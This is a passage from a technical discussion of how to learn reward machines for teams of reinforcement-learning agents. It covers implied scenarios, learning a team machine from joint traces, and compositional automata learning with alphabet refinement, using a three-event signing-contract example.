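More compliant days would not help, because agent 1 would again record only $c$ and $ac$. The missing information is which sequences the two agents recorded on the same day. More varied examples can even create the problem. From $abc$ and $bac$ alone, exact learners would get $ac$ for agent 1 and $bc$ for agent 2, and their machines would together accept only $abc$ and $bac$. With the compliant day on which nobody signed added, the machines would also accept days on which only one agent signed.

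Software engineers call such combinations implied scenarios. In *Inference of Message Sequence Charts*, Alur, Etessami and Yannakakis give the example of a nuclear plant where the amounts of uranium and nitric acid must stay equal. One client adds a unit to both amounts and another doubles both. If either client finishes before the other starts, the amounts stay equal. But the uranium record might receive the addition first and the nitric acid record the doubling first. Starting from one unit of each, the plant then ends up with $(1+1)\times2=4$ units of uranium and $1\times2+1=3$ of nitric acid. Each client and each record has gone through a sequence that also occurs in a good run, so none of them can detect the error.

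Judging each agent by the team's result would at least reveal that something is missing. Agent 1 would record $ac$ with a reward of 1 when agent 2 had also signed, and with a reward of 0 when it had not. As *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) points out, no ordinary reward machine can fit two traces with the same events and different rewards. Agent 1 can notice this contradiction from its own events and the team's result alone, but it cannot tell what caused it. A baseline method in that paper samples each trace repeatedly and estimates the average reward, which is sensible when the variation is noise. Here it would teach agent 1 that signing is rewarded some of the time, and would hide the norm.

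### Learning the team machine first

Joint traces, which record all agents' events in order, contain the missing relation. A learner could infer the team machine from these traces and then project it onto each agent. This requires a recorder that observes every event during training, and a verdict on the team as a whole. Each agent still needs to observe only its own events.

Joint traces of compliant behaviour are not enough, however. The smallest machine that fits $c$, $abc$ and $bac$, with their shorter beginnings as incomplete traces, again has a single transition on $c$, and accepts $ac$. The learner also needs the breaches $ac$ and $bc$, marked as failures. It then finds a machine with three states:

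$$\begin{aligned}&\delta(\text{even},a)=\delta(\text{even},b)=\text{odd},\\ &\delta(\text{odd},a)=\delta(\text{odd},b)=\text{even},\quad \delta(\text{even},c)=\text{closed}.\end{aligned}$$

The machine tracks whether the number of signatures is even or odd, which is correct as long as nobody signs twice. If agent 1 could sign twice, the machine would accept $aac$ until a trace showed otherwise.

Projection then loses the norm again, because agent 1's machine does not read $b$ and so allows $c$ at any time. With the team machine, however, the designer can run the bisimilarity check, see that it now fails, and let agent 1 read $b$ as well.

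Ardon and colleagues tried to learn the team machine in both of their environments and failed in each for a different reason. In the buttons task, ILASP did not find a machine within its one-hour time limit. In the rendezvous task, the team never reached the goal in a million steps, so there was no goal trace to learn from. Faster inference would help only in the buttons task.

### Comparing learnt machines with a reference

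Alternatively, the agents can learn separately, and the designer can compare the composition of their machines with a reference team machine. For the contract, the comparison produces a sequence such as $ac$, which the composition accepts and the reference rejects. The designer needs access to the learnt machines and the reference, but not a recording of the team.

Giving this sequence back to the agents as a counterexample would not work, because agent 1's part of it is $ac$, which is also its part of the compliant sequence $abc$. With $ac$ stored as both a goal trace and an incomplete trace, Ardon and colleagues' procedure would keep adding states and never find a machine.

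The missing $off_2$ transition is a case where a counterexample does help. Agent 2's learnt machine ignores $off_2$, so the learnt machines allow

$$yellow,\ green,\ on_2,\ on_3,\ off_2,\ red,$$

which the hand-written team machine does not. Agent 2's part is $yellow, green, on_2, off_2, red$, and no compliant sequence gives it this part. The designer can therefore store it as an incomplete trace, which forces the learner to add a transition for $off_2$.

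Henry, Mousavi and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Account of Compositional Automata Learning through Alphabet Refinement*, turn this difference into a general test. In the notation used here, let $G$ be the set of sequences known to comply, including unfinished ones, and let $\xi$ be a known breach. The present event sets cannot express the norm if

$$\text{for every agent } i \text{ there is some } \xi'\in G \text{ with } P_i(\xi')=P_i(\xi).$$

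If no known breach meets this condition, some set of local machines fits all the observations. The breach $ac$ meets it, because agent 1's part occurs in $abc$ and agent 2's part occurs in $c$.

Their algorithm learns an unknown system from a "teacher" that reports whether the system allows a given sequence and whether a proposed model is correct. It begins with a separate learner for every event, composes the learners' models and asks the teacher whether the result is correct. If a counterexample shows that the learners' event sets cannot work, the algorithm changes the sets and restarts the learners. Otherwise, it passes the counterexample to the learners it concerns. When the system rejects a sequence, at least one component must reject its part, but the teacher does not reveal which. The learners must therefore work with some unknown answers and revise conclusions that turn out to be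 wrong.

On more than 630 test systems, the algorithm needed up to 100,000 times fewer questions about single sequences than learning the whole system at once. It saves questions when the components are largely independent. The contract would not benefit because one component has to read all three events. For norms with time limits, *Compositional Automata Learning of Timed Synchronous Systems* (2026) extends this kind of learning to components with clocks.

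A designer who already has the complete team machine would usually do better to project it than to have agents relearn it. A reference is most useful when it can classify sequences but nobody can write it out, as with a supervisor who recognises a bad shift but cannot state the rule. A machine that Varricchione and colleagues' method derives from a logical goal would be a poor reference, because it describes only one strategy and would count other lawful sequences as errors.

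If the only reference is a person, the designer can compose the learnt machines, list sequences that they accept and that nobody has observed, and ask the person about each one. The supervisor can then reject $ac$ before any team has tried it. Alur and colleagues automate the search for such sequences in message charts. Deciding whether a finite set of charts implies no others is coNP-complete, but it takes only polynomial time if the local machines must also never get stuck waiting for each other. *Causal closure for MSC languages* (Adsul, Mukund and colleagues, 2005) reports that the question is undecidable for sets of charts in general. Local reward machines avoid this undecidability because they synchronise on shared events and their composition always has finitely many states.
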